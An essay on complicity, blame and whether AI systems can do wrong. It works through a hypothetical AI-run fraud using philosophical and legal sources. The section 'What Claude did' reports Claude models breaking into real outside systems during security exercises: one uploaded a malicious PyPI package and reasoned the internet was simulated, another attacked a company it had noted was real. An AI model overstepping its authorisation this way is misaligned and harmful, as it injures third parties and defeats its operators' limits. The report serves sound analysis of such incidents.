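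The aid organisations are the difficult case because they fed and treated the refugees but knew, or should have known, that the militias would divert some of the supplies and grow stronger. Lepora and Goodin count them as complicit but think that helping may still have been right, because people urgently needed the aid. Mellema, according to his reviewer, assumes that blameless complicity is a contradiction in terms. The disagreement is partly about words, but Lepora and Goodin's usage seems better for someone deciding whether to send food, because it draws attention to the harm even when the good outweighs it.

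Their distinction isn't always easy to apply. They say that the airmen who bombed Dresden together *caused* the outcome, the firestorm, and together *constituted* the wrongful act, the firebombing. Whether a flight counts as a cause or a part therefore depends on which of the two is being described. Chloe's signature raises the same problem. If it only opens a bank account, it contributes to the fraud. If it certifies that the company owns real investments, and the swindler shows the certificate to investors, her signature is one of the lies that make up the fraud.

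Lepora and Goodin think Kutz blurs the distinction between participating and contributing when he explains complicity through participatory intention. In their view, a person participates in a project from inside it but can contribute to it from outside. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Likewise, the United States could lend Britain ships for a war without entering it.

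The charge seems fair against Kutz's book, which starts from people who each do their part in something collective. It is weaker against his 2007 paper, since Larkin can hardly be acting from inside a group that doesn't know he exists. But Larkin does intend to help the burglary succeed, whereas Chloe may think she is selling a service to a stranger. Lepora and Goodin can count Chloe as complicit without finding any participatory intention.

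They set three minimum conditions. The helper must contribute voluntarily and not by accident, must know of the contribution, and must know that what it contributes to is wrong. Culpable ignorance can satisfy either knowledge condition. Anyone who meets all three conditions has a case to answer, though they may have a good answer.

They side with knowledge in the old dispute over whether complicity requires knowledge or purpose. They reply to the slogan "no responsibility without intention" that a knowing helper does intend something. Someone who signs a cheque for a warlord intends to sign it, whether or not she wants him to buy weapons with it. Chloe easily meets the knowledge standard.

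### A formula for blame

Once someone is complicit, Lepora and Goodin grade the blame. Reagle writes out their formula as

$$CB = (RF \times BF \times CF) + (RF \times SP)$$

- CB is the helper's blameworthiness for the act of complicity, before anyone weighs the good that the act may also have done.
- RF is the responsibility factor. It depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that the act contributed, and knew that the principal's act was wrong.
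- BF is the badness of the principal's wrong.
- CF is the size of the helper's contribution.
- SP is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purposes.

In Lepora and Goodin's account, the responsibility factor is zero, and so is the blame, if the act wasn't voluntary or either kind of knowledge is missing. This is why the bank teller bears no blame. "Knowledge" here includes what a person could and should have found out, so ignorance excuses Ana but probably not Ben.

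The contribution factor has several parts, of which "centrality" is the most precise. Lepora and Goodin define it as the share of the possible ways the wrong might happen, weighted by probability, in which the helper's act is necessary. If there is a 20 percent chance that the swindler's plan will need a registered company and an 80 percent chance that he will manage with a cryptocurrency wallet, the centrality of Chloe's papers is 0.2. A contribution also counts for more if it comes late in the chain of events, when there are few chances left for things to go differently, or if nobody can undo it. The helper's role in making the plan matters too.

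Lepora and Goodin assess contributions by looking forward from the moment of acting. A back-up assassin contributes even if the first assassin's shot kills the victim, because the first gun might have jammed. On this view, Chloe can be complicit even if her papers stay in a drawer, which puts Lepora and Goodin closer to Kutz than to Gardner. They go further and say their assessment doesn't depend on whether the wrong ever occurred. That is hard to reconcile with complicity being derivative, since nobody can share in a burglary that never happens.

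As an example, suppose the fraud has a badness of 10 and Chloe and Dev each make a contribution of 0.2. Both act freely and know everything relevant, so each has an RF of 1. Chloe has no stake in the scheme beyond her fee, so her shared purpose is 0. Dev wants the scheme to succeed, so his is 3.

| | RF × BF × CF | RF × SP | CB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 1 × 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 2 |
| Dev | 1 × 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 |

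The equal contributions isolate the effect of Dev's purpose, but they probably understate his contribution. Lepora and Goodin distinguish plan-makers, who help to formulate a plan, from plan-takers, who follow one. Their example of a plan-taker is a scientist who does technical work on a nuclear bomb purely for pay and to someone else's specification. Chloe is in much the same position. Dev suggests improvements, which makes him partly a plan-maker. If that raises his contribution to 0.4, his score becomes 7. If he also adopts the plan as his own and carries out some of it, he may be a co-principal rather than an accomplice, and the formula isn't meant for co-principals.

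### What the numbers mean

Badness has no unit, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Dev is two and a half times as blameworthy as Chloe. If the scale for shared purpose ran ten times higher, Dev would score 32, sixteen times Chloe's score, though nothing about either of them had changed. The scoring is useful for its structure, which shows that coercion can remove all the blame, that indifference to the outcome can't, and that a small contribution to a terrible wrong can be worse than a large contribution to a minor one.

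A reviewer in *Ethics & International Affairs* calls the framework in *On Complicity and Compromise* "a bit clunky" but thinks it will help people work through real predicaments. Reynolds is more sceptical. He argues in *Complicity as Political Rhetoric* that "complicity" has no exact meaning for philosophers to extract, and that the word is useful for persuading people to notice their connections to a wrong. He is right that the figures add no precision to a vague word, but that doesn't make every comparison rhetoric. Dev does what Chloe does and also wants the victims to lose their money, which is a reason to blame him more, however vague the word is.

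A single score also fails to separate what a person is to blame for from how much they are to blame, a distinction Collins and de Haan draw in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*. Chloe's score of 2 could mean a little blame for the whole $400,000 or somewhat more blame for signing the papers. Collins and de Haan argue that shared intentions, influence over one another and common knowledge all expand what members of a group are to blame for. If the swindler and Dev plan together, Dev may therefore be to blame for more of the swindler's acts than Chloe is, as well as being more to blame.

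A more specific problem with the formula is that badness appears only in its first half. If the wrong were a massacre with a badness of 100 and everything else stayed the same, Chloe would score 20 and Dev 23. Wanting a massacre would add only as much blame as wanting a swindle, and the two helpers would be almost equally to blame, which can't be right. Multiplying shared purpose by badness as well, or building badness into the scale for shared purpose, would fix this.

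### Wanting it without helping

If contribution is zero and shared purpose is 3, the formula gives a score of 3. A stranger who only read about the fraud and hoped it would succeed would then be more to blame than Chloe, who signed the papers.

Lepora and Goodin avoid this by deciding first who is complicit. An act that could never have affected the wrong isn't complicity, whatever else may be bad about it, so the formula doesn't apply to the stranger. The responsibility factor leads to the same result, since a person can't know that he is contributing if his act couldn't contribute. But this approach creates a sudden jump, because if the stranger posts one encouraging comment, with a contribution of 0.001, his score goes from nothing to 3.01.

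In his 2011 paper, Mellema gives more weight to whether a person wanted the wrong to happen. He describes an American case, *State v. Lucas*, in which two men set out to rob a business and one of them also robbed a security guard. The court held that the other man was not complicit in robbing the guard, because that robbery was neither planned nor reasonably foreseeable. Mellema thinks the other man could be morally complicit in it if he had strongly wanted it to happen. He adds that silence out of approval is worse than silence out of fear.

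The comparison of silences is plausible, but the conclusion about the guard is not. If the man's silence encouraged his companion, he contributed. If it had no effect and could have had none, people may blame him for his ugly approval, but approving of the robbery is different from sharing in it. Jensen's example of a lookout whom everyone expects to sleep through the job suggests the same thing. Shared purpose seems to make a contribution worse, but not to replace one.

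### A wrong or only a bad outcome

The badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, not the guilt of whoever commits it. Lepora and Goodin illustrate this with Sam, who threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim shoots the woman. He has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Lepora and Goodin argue that the law should not tie an accomplice's blame to the principal's, and that each person's blame should depend on the wrong and on that person's own part in it.

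This matters when the AI agent replaces the swindler. If the agent does wrong but can't be blamed for it, Chloe still scores 2. If the agent is more like the hailstorm, the investors lose just as much, but there is no principal wrongdoing to put into the formula. The agent's act also isn't wrong, so Chloe can't know that it is. On a strict reading, her RF therefore falls to zero, and so does her blame for complicity.

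Lepora and Goodin count bad outcomes as the results of a wrong that the helper contributed to. If BF stood for the badness of the outcome itself, Chloe would keep her 2, but the same calculation would apply to a man who knowingly opens a sluice gate and lets a flood into a village. He is gravely to blame, but he isn't the flood's accomplice.

Dev's extra 3 also depends on the agent having purposes he can share. If it has none, SP is zero and Dev drops to Chloe's level, although he still wants 40 people to lose their money. The obvious remedy is to blame him directly for wanting that, whether or not the agent has any purposes.

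## Can an AI system do wrong?

If the swindler is again an AI agent, it matters whether the 40 investors were wronged or merely unlucky. That depends on whether a moral requirement, such as the one against cheating people out of their savings, applied to the agent. Whether the agent is also to blame is a separate question, as it was for Kaiserman's insane killer.

### Two kinds of moral agent

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent is one whose acts can be morally right or wrong ("deontic" means having to do with duty). A responsible moral agent is one that others can also hold to account, so it can be culpable. An agent can be deontic without being responsible, but every responsible agent must also be deontic, because nobody can be to blame for a wrong they were incapable of committing.

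One of Semler's examples is Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, who has a serious cognitive impairment and kills animals, and eventually a person, without quite meaning to. Lennie has some idea that he has done wrong. Semler thinks he has, but that he isn't responsible for it. A more familiar example is a child who punches a classmate. The punch is wrong, but few people would hold the child to account as they would an adult.

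A being can do wrong only if it acts intentionally and has moral concepts. A patch of ice that injures a pedestrian doesn't act. A lion acts but has no notion of wrongness, so it does no wrong when it kills a gazelle. Conforming to moral rules isn't enough to meet these conditions, because a toddler who shares his toys only to get more playtime would stop if selfishness got him more.

To be culpable, a being must also respond to moral reasons and understand why acts are wrong. Semler sets a high standard for this understanding. She denies Huckleberry Finn credit for protecting Jim, who has escaped from slavery, because Huck thinks he is doing wrong and doesn't understand why protecting Jim is right. Many readers would give Huck credit, and if they are right, responsibility requires less understanding than she supposes.

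Someone might object that Suzie is only partly responsible, so we don't need a separate kind of agent to explain the case. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees but being open to moral evaluation doesn't. She also points out that a man coerced into stealing a colleague's dog does wrong without being responsible for it. If this can be true of a single act, there could be a being for whom it is true of every wrong act.

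The inference is open to doubt, because the dog thief is an ordinary adult who is normally responsible for what he does. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, distinguishes forward-looking duties from backward-looking blame, but bases both on the same capacities to deliberate, evaluate one's reasons and act on the result. On that view, a being that can't be culpable has no duties to break. But a psychopath who knows which acts are wrong and is unmoved by moral reasons can still refrain from violence because he fears prison. A requirement he can meet, for whatever reason, can plausibly bind him, so wrongdoers who are never culpable do seem possible.

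Whether an AI system can do wrong affects what counts as a responsibility gap. If a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and it walks off with the money, Semler sees no gap, because the manager did wrong and the giraffe did not. If officials put a child in charge of welfare payments and the child shares them out unfairly, nobody is to blame for that wrong, though the officials are to blame for appointing the child. Krook's gap, a crime for which no one can be held liable, is a gap in Semler's stricter sense only if the AI agent, like the child, can do wrong.

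### Moral agents that feel nothing

A common reason for denying that AI systems could be moral agents of either kind is that they aren't conscious. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) argues that moral agency doesn't require phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as how pain feels. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means only that information is available to it for reasoning and memory. She then asks whether each of the same four capacities requires feeling.

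On the standard theory, an action is intentional when beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. These mental states need not feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but that belief doesn't feel like anything. Someone can want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing.

Among moral concepts, pain looks like the hardest case. A being that had never felt pain would lack first-hand knowledge of it, but could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Everyone relies on this kind of knowledge when thinking about someone else's pain, and Semler thinks it is enough to know one's obligations.

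Responding to moral reasons has three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that will injure a bystander or a slow one that will injure nobody. He has to notice that the quick route will injure someone, count that as a reason against taking it, and be able to change his route because of it. Feelings often help people do this, but fear and self-interest also interfere, and Semler sees no step that requires a feeling.

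She borrows her tests for moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and draw a conclusion about a similar case. Again, none of these tests involves feeling. As for empathy, she thinks it is enough to represent accurately what another person feels, without feeling it too.

*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) takes the opposite view. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie might give to charity or betray its friends, but it would never feel sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks it would not be a moral agent, because understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain feels like. She says the same of algorithms. A robot might offer to carry a person's heavy shopping,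 but it would only be following an instruction. The person's aching arms would not give it a reason to help, because nothing matters to it.

Semler uses the zombie to argue the opposite. Her zombie harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. She sees no reason why its lack of feeling should stop anyone from holding it responsible. But her argument assumes the zombie *knows* it did wrong, which Véliz denies.

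Semler's stronger argument is that people constantly understand experiences they haven't had. Nobody can imagine being an octopus, yet people can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. But everyone in these examples has felt some pain, and Véliz requires no more than that. Semler admits that her claim about a being with no feelings at all is partly speculative, and says her opponents must explain why a little experience of pain would be enough for understanding the rest of morality. They do need to explain that, but she arguably also needs to explain how a being to which nothing has ever felt good or bad could understand why suffering matters.

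Another objection concerns motivation. A moral agent has to be motivated to act well, and Véliz holds that people are motivated by imagining the pleasure or pain they might cause. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If someone can help a stranger because it is right, and not to feel good, then feelings aren't the only motive. A being without consciousness could desire that others do well. It might even be less selfish than people, because getting what it wanted for itself would bring it no pleasure.

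This reply answers the crude version of the objection, that all motivation comes from one's own feelings. It is less effective against the view that really wanting others to do well involves caring about them in a way one can feel. Semler relies on her view that a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action, and a reader who rejects that view can reject the reply. She also concedes that her argument won't persuade people whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central place. For example, if blame is partly a demand for remorse, a being without feelings might do wrong without being an appropriate target of blame.

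### Sentences without commitments

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models don't own what they produce. A person who makes a promise takes on a commitment and can later keep it, break it or disown it. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires this kind of agency, which in turn requires treating one's acts as one's own and having "intrinsic intentionality", meaning thoughts that are about something for the thinker and not just for an observer. He regards the two together as the free will that responsibility needs, and concludes that language models lack it.

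Keshet illustrates intentionality with a dog and a thermometer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading has meaning only for the people who look at it. He puts language models in the same category as the thermometer.

A language model calculates how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is and selects one, often with some randomness. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, which may look like choice. Keshet is right that randomness isn't authorship, but his verdict would be the same for a model that has no randomness and always selects the most probable word.

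Keshet's argument depends on the claim that selecting words statistically can't amount to weighing reasons. That is harder to show, because a description of neurons firing wouldn't mention reasons either. He allows that human minds may be physical, so he has to say what is special about this mechanism. Part of his answer is that models learn to predict human text and don't sample their own outputs in training. That leaves out reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model produce its own outputs and adjust it according to the results. This doesn't show that models have commitments, but it weakens his argument from how they learn.

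His argument from inconsistency is better. A model may say that people ought to keep promises, then justify breaking them in another conversation, and treat neither statement as binding. People contradict themselves too, but a sincere person feels obliged to withdraw one of the claims.

Keshet is writing about blame. He accepts that a model's output can fall short of a moral standard, just as a forecast can be wrong. But if the comparison with the thermometer is right, an AI system cannot do wrong in Semler's sense either, because a system whose states mean nothing to it has no intentions to act on.

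The two sides disagree less about existing AI than they seem to. Semler's paper concerns what someone could build in principle. In her January 2025 thesis, she argues that the language models and reinforcement-learning systems of the time had no beliefs, desires or intentions, so they weren't even deontic moral agents. She could accept most of what Keshet says about those systems, since his argument doesn't mention consciousness.

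Her dispute with Véliz is partly about what words like "understand", "value" and "reason" mean. Semler uses them for abilities, while Véliz thinks they also involve feeling. They would therefore still disagree even if they agreed on what a robot can do and that it feels nothing. They need to settle whether morality should bind only beings that feel, and why. The example of corporations, which many philosophers count as moral agents, doesn't settle this, because a corporation has no feelings of its own but its members do.

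### Evil without a mind

The idea that machines can do evil without minds goes back to Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which argues that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, started from the traditional division between moral evil, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes, and argued that autonomous software was producing a hybrid of the two.

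On this account, whether a system is an agent and whether it is evil both depend on the "level of abstraction", the set of features used to describe it. At a given level, an agent is anything that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus and can change the rules by which its state changes. The observer sets a moral threshold on those features, and an agent is evil if any of its actions crosses the threshold. In the investment scheme, the feature might be money obtained through false statements and the threshold might be zero, in which case the AI agent exceeded it by $400,000.

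Floridi and Sanders accept that animals and organisations can also be moral agents on this account. The account is useful for deciding which systems to stop, but it doesn't settle whether they did wrong. A threshold marks what an observer won't tolerate, and crossing it doesn't show that the agent ought to have done something else. Semler agrees with them that there is more to moral evaluation than responsibility, but thinks a system without mental states doesn't act, however sophisticated it is.

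### What Claude did

Philosophers have mostly had to argue about hypothetical robots, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyses real cases. On four occasions, Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

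In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. At one point it wrote that doing this to the real PyPI would not be okay, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to other copies of the model, they judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly identified only 1 percent as real.

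Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, wrote that the company was real, and attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic's first account of three of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned because it showed biased reasoning and recklessness.

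"Misaligned" describes behaviour that departs from what a system's developers or users want from it, which need not be wrong. An AI agent is aligned with a swindler if it carries out his fraud and misaligned with him if it refuses. Anthropic wants Claude not to harm outsiders, so in these incidents the misaligned behaviour was also harmful. But calling it misaligned only compares a product with its maker's aims, as a car maker does when it calls brakes faulty. That comparison doesn't establish whether the model had a duty of its own or was to blame for breaking it.

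"Reckless" sounds more like blame. In criminal law, it usually describes someone who knowingly takes an unjustified risk. Anthropic uses it for a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm, and a system could have that tendency without knowing anything. The company also calls Mythos 5's assessment of its situation "negligent" and says that another model should have "known better", though it qualifies this with "in a sense".

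The company's experiments are better evidence than its vocabulary. Researchers replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, which is close to Semler's test of whether an agent would have acted differently if its reasons had been different. Opus 4.7 interacted with the real business's site in about 69 percent of unaltered replays. Adding a record showing that the business was genuine barely changed that rate. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

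Mythos 5 was less responsive to evidence that the internet was real. Stronger evidence, added just before it committed to uploading the package, raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a line stated outright that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

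A system's failure to respond to a reason doesn't prove that it can't, since human burglars also ignore reasons they could respond to. Opus 4.7 clearly registered the lack of permission and changed course, which are two of the three parts of responding to reasons. It is less clear whether it treated the lack of permission as a *moral* reason. Training a system to stay within its instructions could produce the same behavior even if the system didn't understand why breaking in is wrong, much like the toddler who shares his toys to get extra playtime. A better test would keep the instructions fixed and vary only the harm to outsiders. The Mythos 5 replays came closest to this, and the prospect of real harm made little difference in them.

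The models' own statements are not conclusive evidence of whether they can do wrong. Anthropic now says that in July it relied too much on what Claude said it believed. The same caution about relying on a model's statements applies to Mythos 5's remark about the real PyPI, which might otherwise be good evidence that the model has moral concepts.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident, largely because the model tried to stop. People also judge a human wrongdoer less harshly for being reluctant, but Anthropic may only mean that a system that tries to stop is easier to make safe.

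These results make it harder to say that AI systems have almost no moral competence, as Semler did in early 2025. They don't answer her more basic objection that such systems have no beliefs or intentions and therefore don't act. If that objection holds, the agent in the investment scheme did no wrong. Otherwise it probably did, but whether it understood enough to be culpable is doubtful. Many people readily blame machines, but this doesn't show that the machines deserve blame.

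### Three possibilities

Three possible descriptions of the agent that ran the scheme remain. Floridi and Sanders would choose the middle one, but only because their criteria for a wrong are less demanding than the table's.

| The agent's fraud was | What would make this true | Closest comparison | What Chloe and Dev helped with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither wrong nor culpable | The agent has no intentions or no moral concepts. Véliz and Keshet support this, as does Semler for the systems of early 2025. | A hailstorm, or a lion | A harmful process with no wrongdoer in it, apart from any humans |
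| Wrong but not culpable | The agent acts intentionally and has moral concepts, but doesn't respond to moral reasons or doesn't understand them. | Lennie, or Kaiserman's insane killer | A wrong whose author is not to blame |
| Wrong and culpable | The agent also responds to moral reasons and understands them. Semler thinks a future system could do this without consciousness. | The human swindler | A wrong whose author is to blame |

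## Can there be an accomplice without a guilty principal?

On two of the three descriptions of the AI agent, Chloe and Dev helped with a fraud for which the agent isn't to blame. Courts have dealt with similar situations for centuries. Young children, insane people and people who have the facts wrong can all do serious harm without being guilty of a crime, and courts must then decide how to treat anyone else who was involved and knew better.

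### No accessory without a principal

In *Vaux's case* (1592), Vaux gave his victim poison and pretended it was a fertility drug. The victim drank it while Vaux was elsewhere, and died. Lanham, in *Accomplices, Principals and Causation*, explains that the court was tempted to treat Vaux as an accessory, but there could be no accessory without a principal, and the only other person involved was the victim. The court held that Vaux was guilty of the murder himself.

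For a long time, nobody could try an accessory until a court had convicted the principal, and this rule let some accessories go free. In an 1839 case, the prosecution alleged that the defendant had persuaded a woman to poison herself with arsenic. Suicide was then a crime, so the woman was the principal, but no court could convict her because she was dead, and the judge directed an acquittal.

English law has since dropped that requirement. *Participating in Crime* (2007), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales, explains that a court can convict an accomplice even if the police never catch the principal or an earlier jury acquitted him. A draft code from the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission takes a similar approach. But the prosecution must normally still prove that somebody committed the crime. If a man hands his friend a syringe of heroin and the friend injects it and dies,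 the man isn't an accomplice to the death, because injecting oneself is not an offence.

It is difficult to treat a human as an AI agent's accomplice because the agent, which the law regards as software, has committed no crime. The fact that nobody can put the agent on trial makes no difference.

### Why helping isn't causing

The old rule would matter less if courts could hold helpers responsible for the harm they cause. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish gave the standard explanation of why they don't in a 1985 article. In criminal law, a person's free and informed choice normally breaks the chain of causation, so only that person is treated as causing what follows.

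Capps (2020), in *Accomplice Liability*, illustrates the idea with a theft. Alice pays Peter to move Violet's wallet into Alice's purse while she distracts Violet. Peter's decision comes between what Alice did and the loss of the wallet, so on the usual view Alice didn't commit the theft, and she can be convicted only under a separate doctrine, complicity. If Peter had programmed a drone to take the wallet, no one else's choice would have come between what he did and the loss, so he would have committed the theft himself.

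Natural events don't break the chain of causation either. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, describes a driver who takes a car with bald tyres and bad brakes over a mountain road in winter, skids and kills someone. The death also depended on a rainstorm, a drop in temperature and a hitchhiker at the roadside, but nobody thinks the driver less guilty because of them. Yet a father who recklessly lends his car to a daredevil son seems less guilty than the son who crashes it. Kadish admits he doesn't find this distinction between natural events and human actions rationally convincing. He suspects it comes from a deeply ingrained way of seeing human action, perhaps a product of evolution.

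Under this explanation, Chloe seems to be responsible whether or not the AI agent chooses freely. If it does, its choice breaks the causal chain between her papers and the investors' losses, but the agent is then a wrongdoer and she can be its accomplice. If it doesn't, it is like the drone or the ice on the road, and nothing breaks the chain.

Chloe could still escape conviction in practice. The law doesn't recognise software as an offender, so even an AI agent that chose freely would not be a principal in court. An unbroken causal chain only makes it possible that Chloe caused the losses, and the rules for convicting people who act through others require more than a contribution.

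### Acting through the innocent

Someone who uses a blameless person to commit a crime is guilty as a principal. Lawyers call the blameless person an innocent agent, a term that predates AI and refers to a human being. *Innocent agency*, the Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide to part of the federal criminal code, gives an English example from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison and told her it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself.

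The Court of Appeal faced a harder case in 1975, *Regina v Cogan and Another*, usually called *Cogan and Leak*. Leak forced his wife to have sex with his friend Cogan. The court quashed Cogan's conviction for rape because he had believed that she consented, which was then a defence even if the belief was unreasonable. But it upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting. The judges held that Cogan's acquittal did not mean there had been no rape, and that Leak had been using Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

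Lanham finds three grounds for this decision: Leak caused the rape, he acted through an innocent agent, and he aided and abetted it. The third is hard to reconcile with the old rule, because there was no guilty principal for Leak to aid.

Kadish objected that rape, like getting married, is something a person can only do with his own body. Yeager replied in *Helping, Doing, and the Grammar of Complicity* (1996) that the objection would presumably disappear if Leak had used an object, so it is strange that using another man should make a difference. The dispute matters for the investment scheme because Gardner thinks that nobody can deceive through another person either. If he is right, and the same is true of deceiving through software, no human deceived the 40 investors unless Chloe's papers were among the lies.

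Other courts have convicted people as accomplices to someone who had a complete excuse. In *Bourne* (1952), which Lanham also discusses, a man forced his wife to have intercourse with a dog. The prosecution didn't charge her, and the Court of Criminal Appeal was prepared to assume that duress would have excused her. It still held her husband guilty as a "principal in the second degree", the old term for an accomplice who is present at the crime.

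According to LawTeacher's *R v Millward* (2018), a case summary for students, the employer in *Millward* (1994) told a worker to drive a tractor on the highway with a poorly maintained tow-hitch. The trailer came loose, hit a car and killed a passenger. The jury acquitted the worker of causing death by reckless driving but convicted the employer of procuring the offence, even though the employer had used neither force nor lies. The Law Commission cites *Millward* alongside *Cogan and Leak* as authority for convicting an accomplice when there is no principal offender.

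A perpetrator's blamelessness therefore does not by itself prevent someone else from being an accomplice. But Leak, Bourne and the employer each caused the other person to act, by persuasion, force or an order.

### Chloe between two rules

Chloe did nothing like that, because the AI agent already had its plan when it hired her, and she supplied something it could use. Under the Australian code, a defendant must "procure" the conduct of another person, which the Attorney-General's Department takes to mean intentionally causing it or bringing it about. The department's guidance distinguishes procuring from aiding, and Chloe only aided the agent.

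The AI agent also isn't "another person", but this matters less. A swindler who has an AI agent commit his fraud is like Peter with the drone, and a court could convict him without relying on any doctrine about innocent people.

One of the Law Commission's examples is close to Dev's case. A nine-year-old boy tells his father that he has decided to attack a younger child. The father urges him to go ahead, and he does. Under the Commission's proposed rules, the father hasn't committed the assault through an innocent agent, because the boy had already made up his mind and the father didn't cause the attack. The result would be different if the boy were already hitting the child and his father urged him to step up the attack, because causing someone to continue is enough. So if Dev's suggestions led the agent to defraud more people, he may be a principal for the additional losses. If the agent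 would have carried on in the same way without him, he is in the same position as the father whose son had already decided.

Chloe's closest counterpart in the report is an adult who gives a nine-year-old a loaded gun, knowing that the child wants to cause someone serious harm. The Law Commission thinks it would be very unsatisfactory if the adult were not guilty of the shooting that follows, and few people would disagree. It is less clear that the adult *caused* the shooting if the plan was the child's own. The example is persuasive partly because a loaded gun is so dangerous in a child's hands, whereas a set of company papers is much less dangerous by itself.

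So neither rule covers Chloe. She isn't an accomplice in the ordinary way because there is no guilty principal, and she isn't a principal because she didn't bring the fraud about.

### Treating the agent as a flood

The simplest solution is to drop the idea of complicity. Chloe could be responsible for the investors' losses in the same way that someone who opens a sluice gate is responsible for flooding a village.

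In *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, Moore thinks that a separate doctrine for accomplices is unnecessary even when the principal is human. Among the "bad reasons" for having one, he lists the argument that the principal's choice breaks the causal chain. We can treat an AI agent as a natural cause, like a flood, without accepting Moore's view, because even on the standard view only free human choices break the chain.

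This explains Chloe's responsibility well if the agent needed her papers. Surprisingly, it also means that Ben might be answerable for helping a machine when he would not have been answerable for giving a man the same help. Complicity usually requires intention or knowledge, but recklessness can be enough for someone who causes harm directly, as it is for the driver with bald tyres, and Ben suspected something but collected the parcels anyway. Kadish argues that the law could defensibly punish reckless help too, which would remove the oddity, but he doesn't recommend it because he thinks America already overuses its criminal law.

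Lanham would set a higher standard for causation. He accepts that a person who instigates a crime can contribute so much that he becomes a principal, but he doesn't think merely supplying the means is enough. He criticises an American decision that a man had caused a death by providing the means of suicide. His caution has less force here, because the victim in that case made the final choice, while the comparison with a flood assumes that the AI agent makes no real choice.

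Help that made no difference is a more serious problem for this approach. If the agent never used Chloe's papers and ignored Dev's suggestions, neither of them caused anything, although both may have tried. The approach also suits some crimes better than others. Homicide is mostly about causing a death, whereas fraud requires dishonest conduct, such as lying, and Chloe may not have lied. Whether she did could decide the case in court, but it hardly matters morally, since knowingly causing people to lose their savings is bad enough without a lie.

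### A wrong with nobody to blame

Yeager describes legal scholar George Fletcher's "broad" theory of complicity, which separates the wrongfulness of an act from the guilt of whoever performs it. On this theory, a helper can be an accomplice to a wrong even if the person who committed it has an excuse. The theory explains *Bourne* well, and Kaiserman relies on the same separation when he discusses the insane killer.

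If the AI agent can do wrong but can't be culpable, the theory makes Chloe and Dev accomplices to the whole fraud. This holds even if the agent would have succeeded without them, unless the theory also requires an accomplice to make a difference. Whether Ben is an accomplice would depend on whether deliberately not asking counts as knowing, just as it would with a human swindler.

If the agent, like a hailstorm, can't do wrong, Fletcher's theory covers neither Chloe nor Dev. *Cogan and Leak* shows that there can be a wrong when the person who performs the physical act is not guilty, but not that there can be a wrong without a wrongdoer. The judges remarked that nobody outside a court of law would say Leak's wife had not been raped, and one might defend the theory by adding that nobody would tell the 40 investors they had merely had bad luck. But Leak did wrong, and Yeager thinks Cogan was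 also at fault, because he carried on although the wife sobbed throughout.

### Looking for a human principal

The real principal may be the operator or the company that developed the agent, rather than the agent itself. Complicity would then work in the usual way, with one human helping another. But this operator asked for lawful earnings, and so did not use the agent to commit fraud. The Law Commission imagines a father who sends his six-year-old son to the shop with money for a carton of milk. If the boy takes the milk without paying, the father isn't guilty of theft, because he wasn't dishonest. Yeager adds that a person can cause something inadvertently but can't *use* somebody inadvertently.

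The operator may still have been careless. In another of the Commission's examples, a man leaves a loaded shotgun on the kitchen table, and his seven-year-old son picks it up and accidentally kills the postman. The man hasn't acted through his son, but he may be guilty of manslaughter if leaving the gun there was grossly negligent. An operator who gives an agent a budget and a vague instruction to make money, then stops paying attention, may be similarly at fault.

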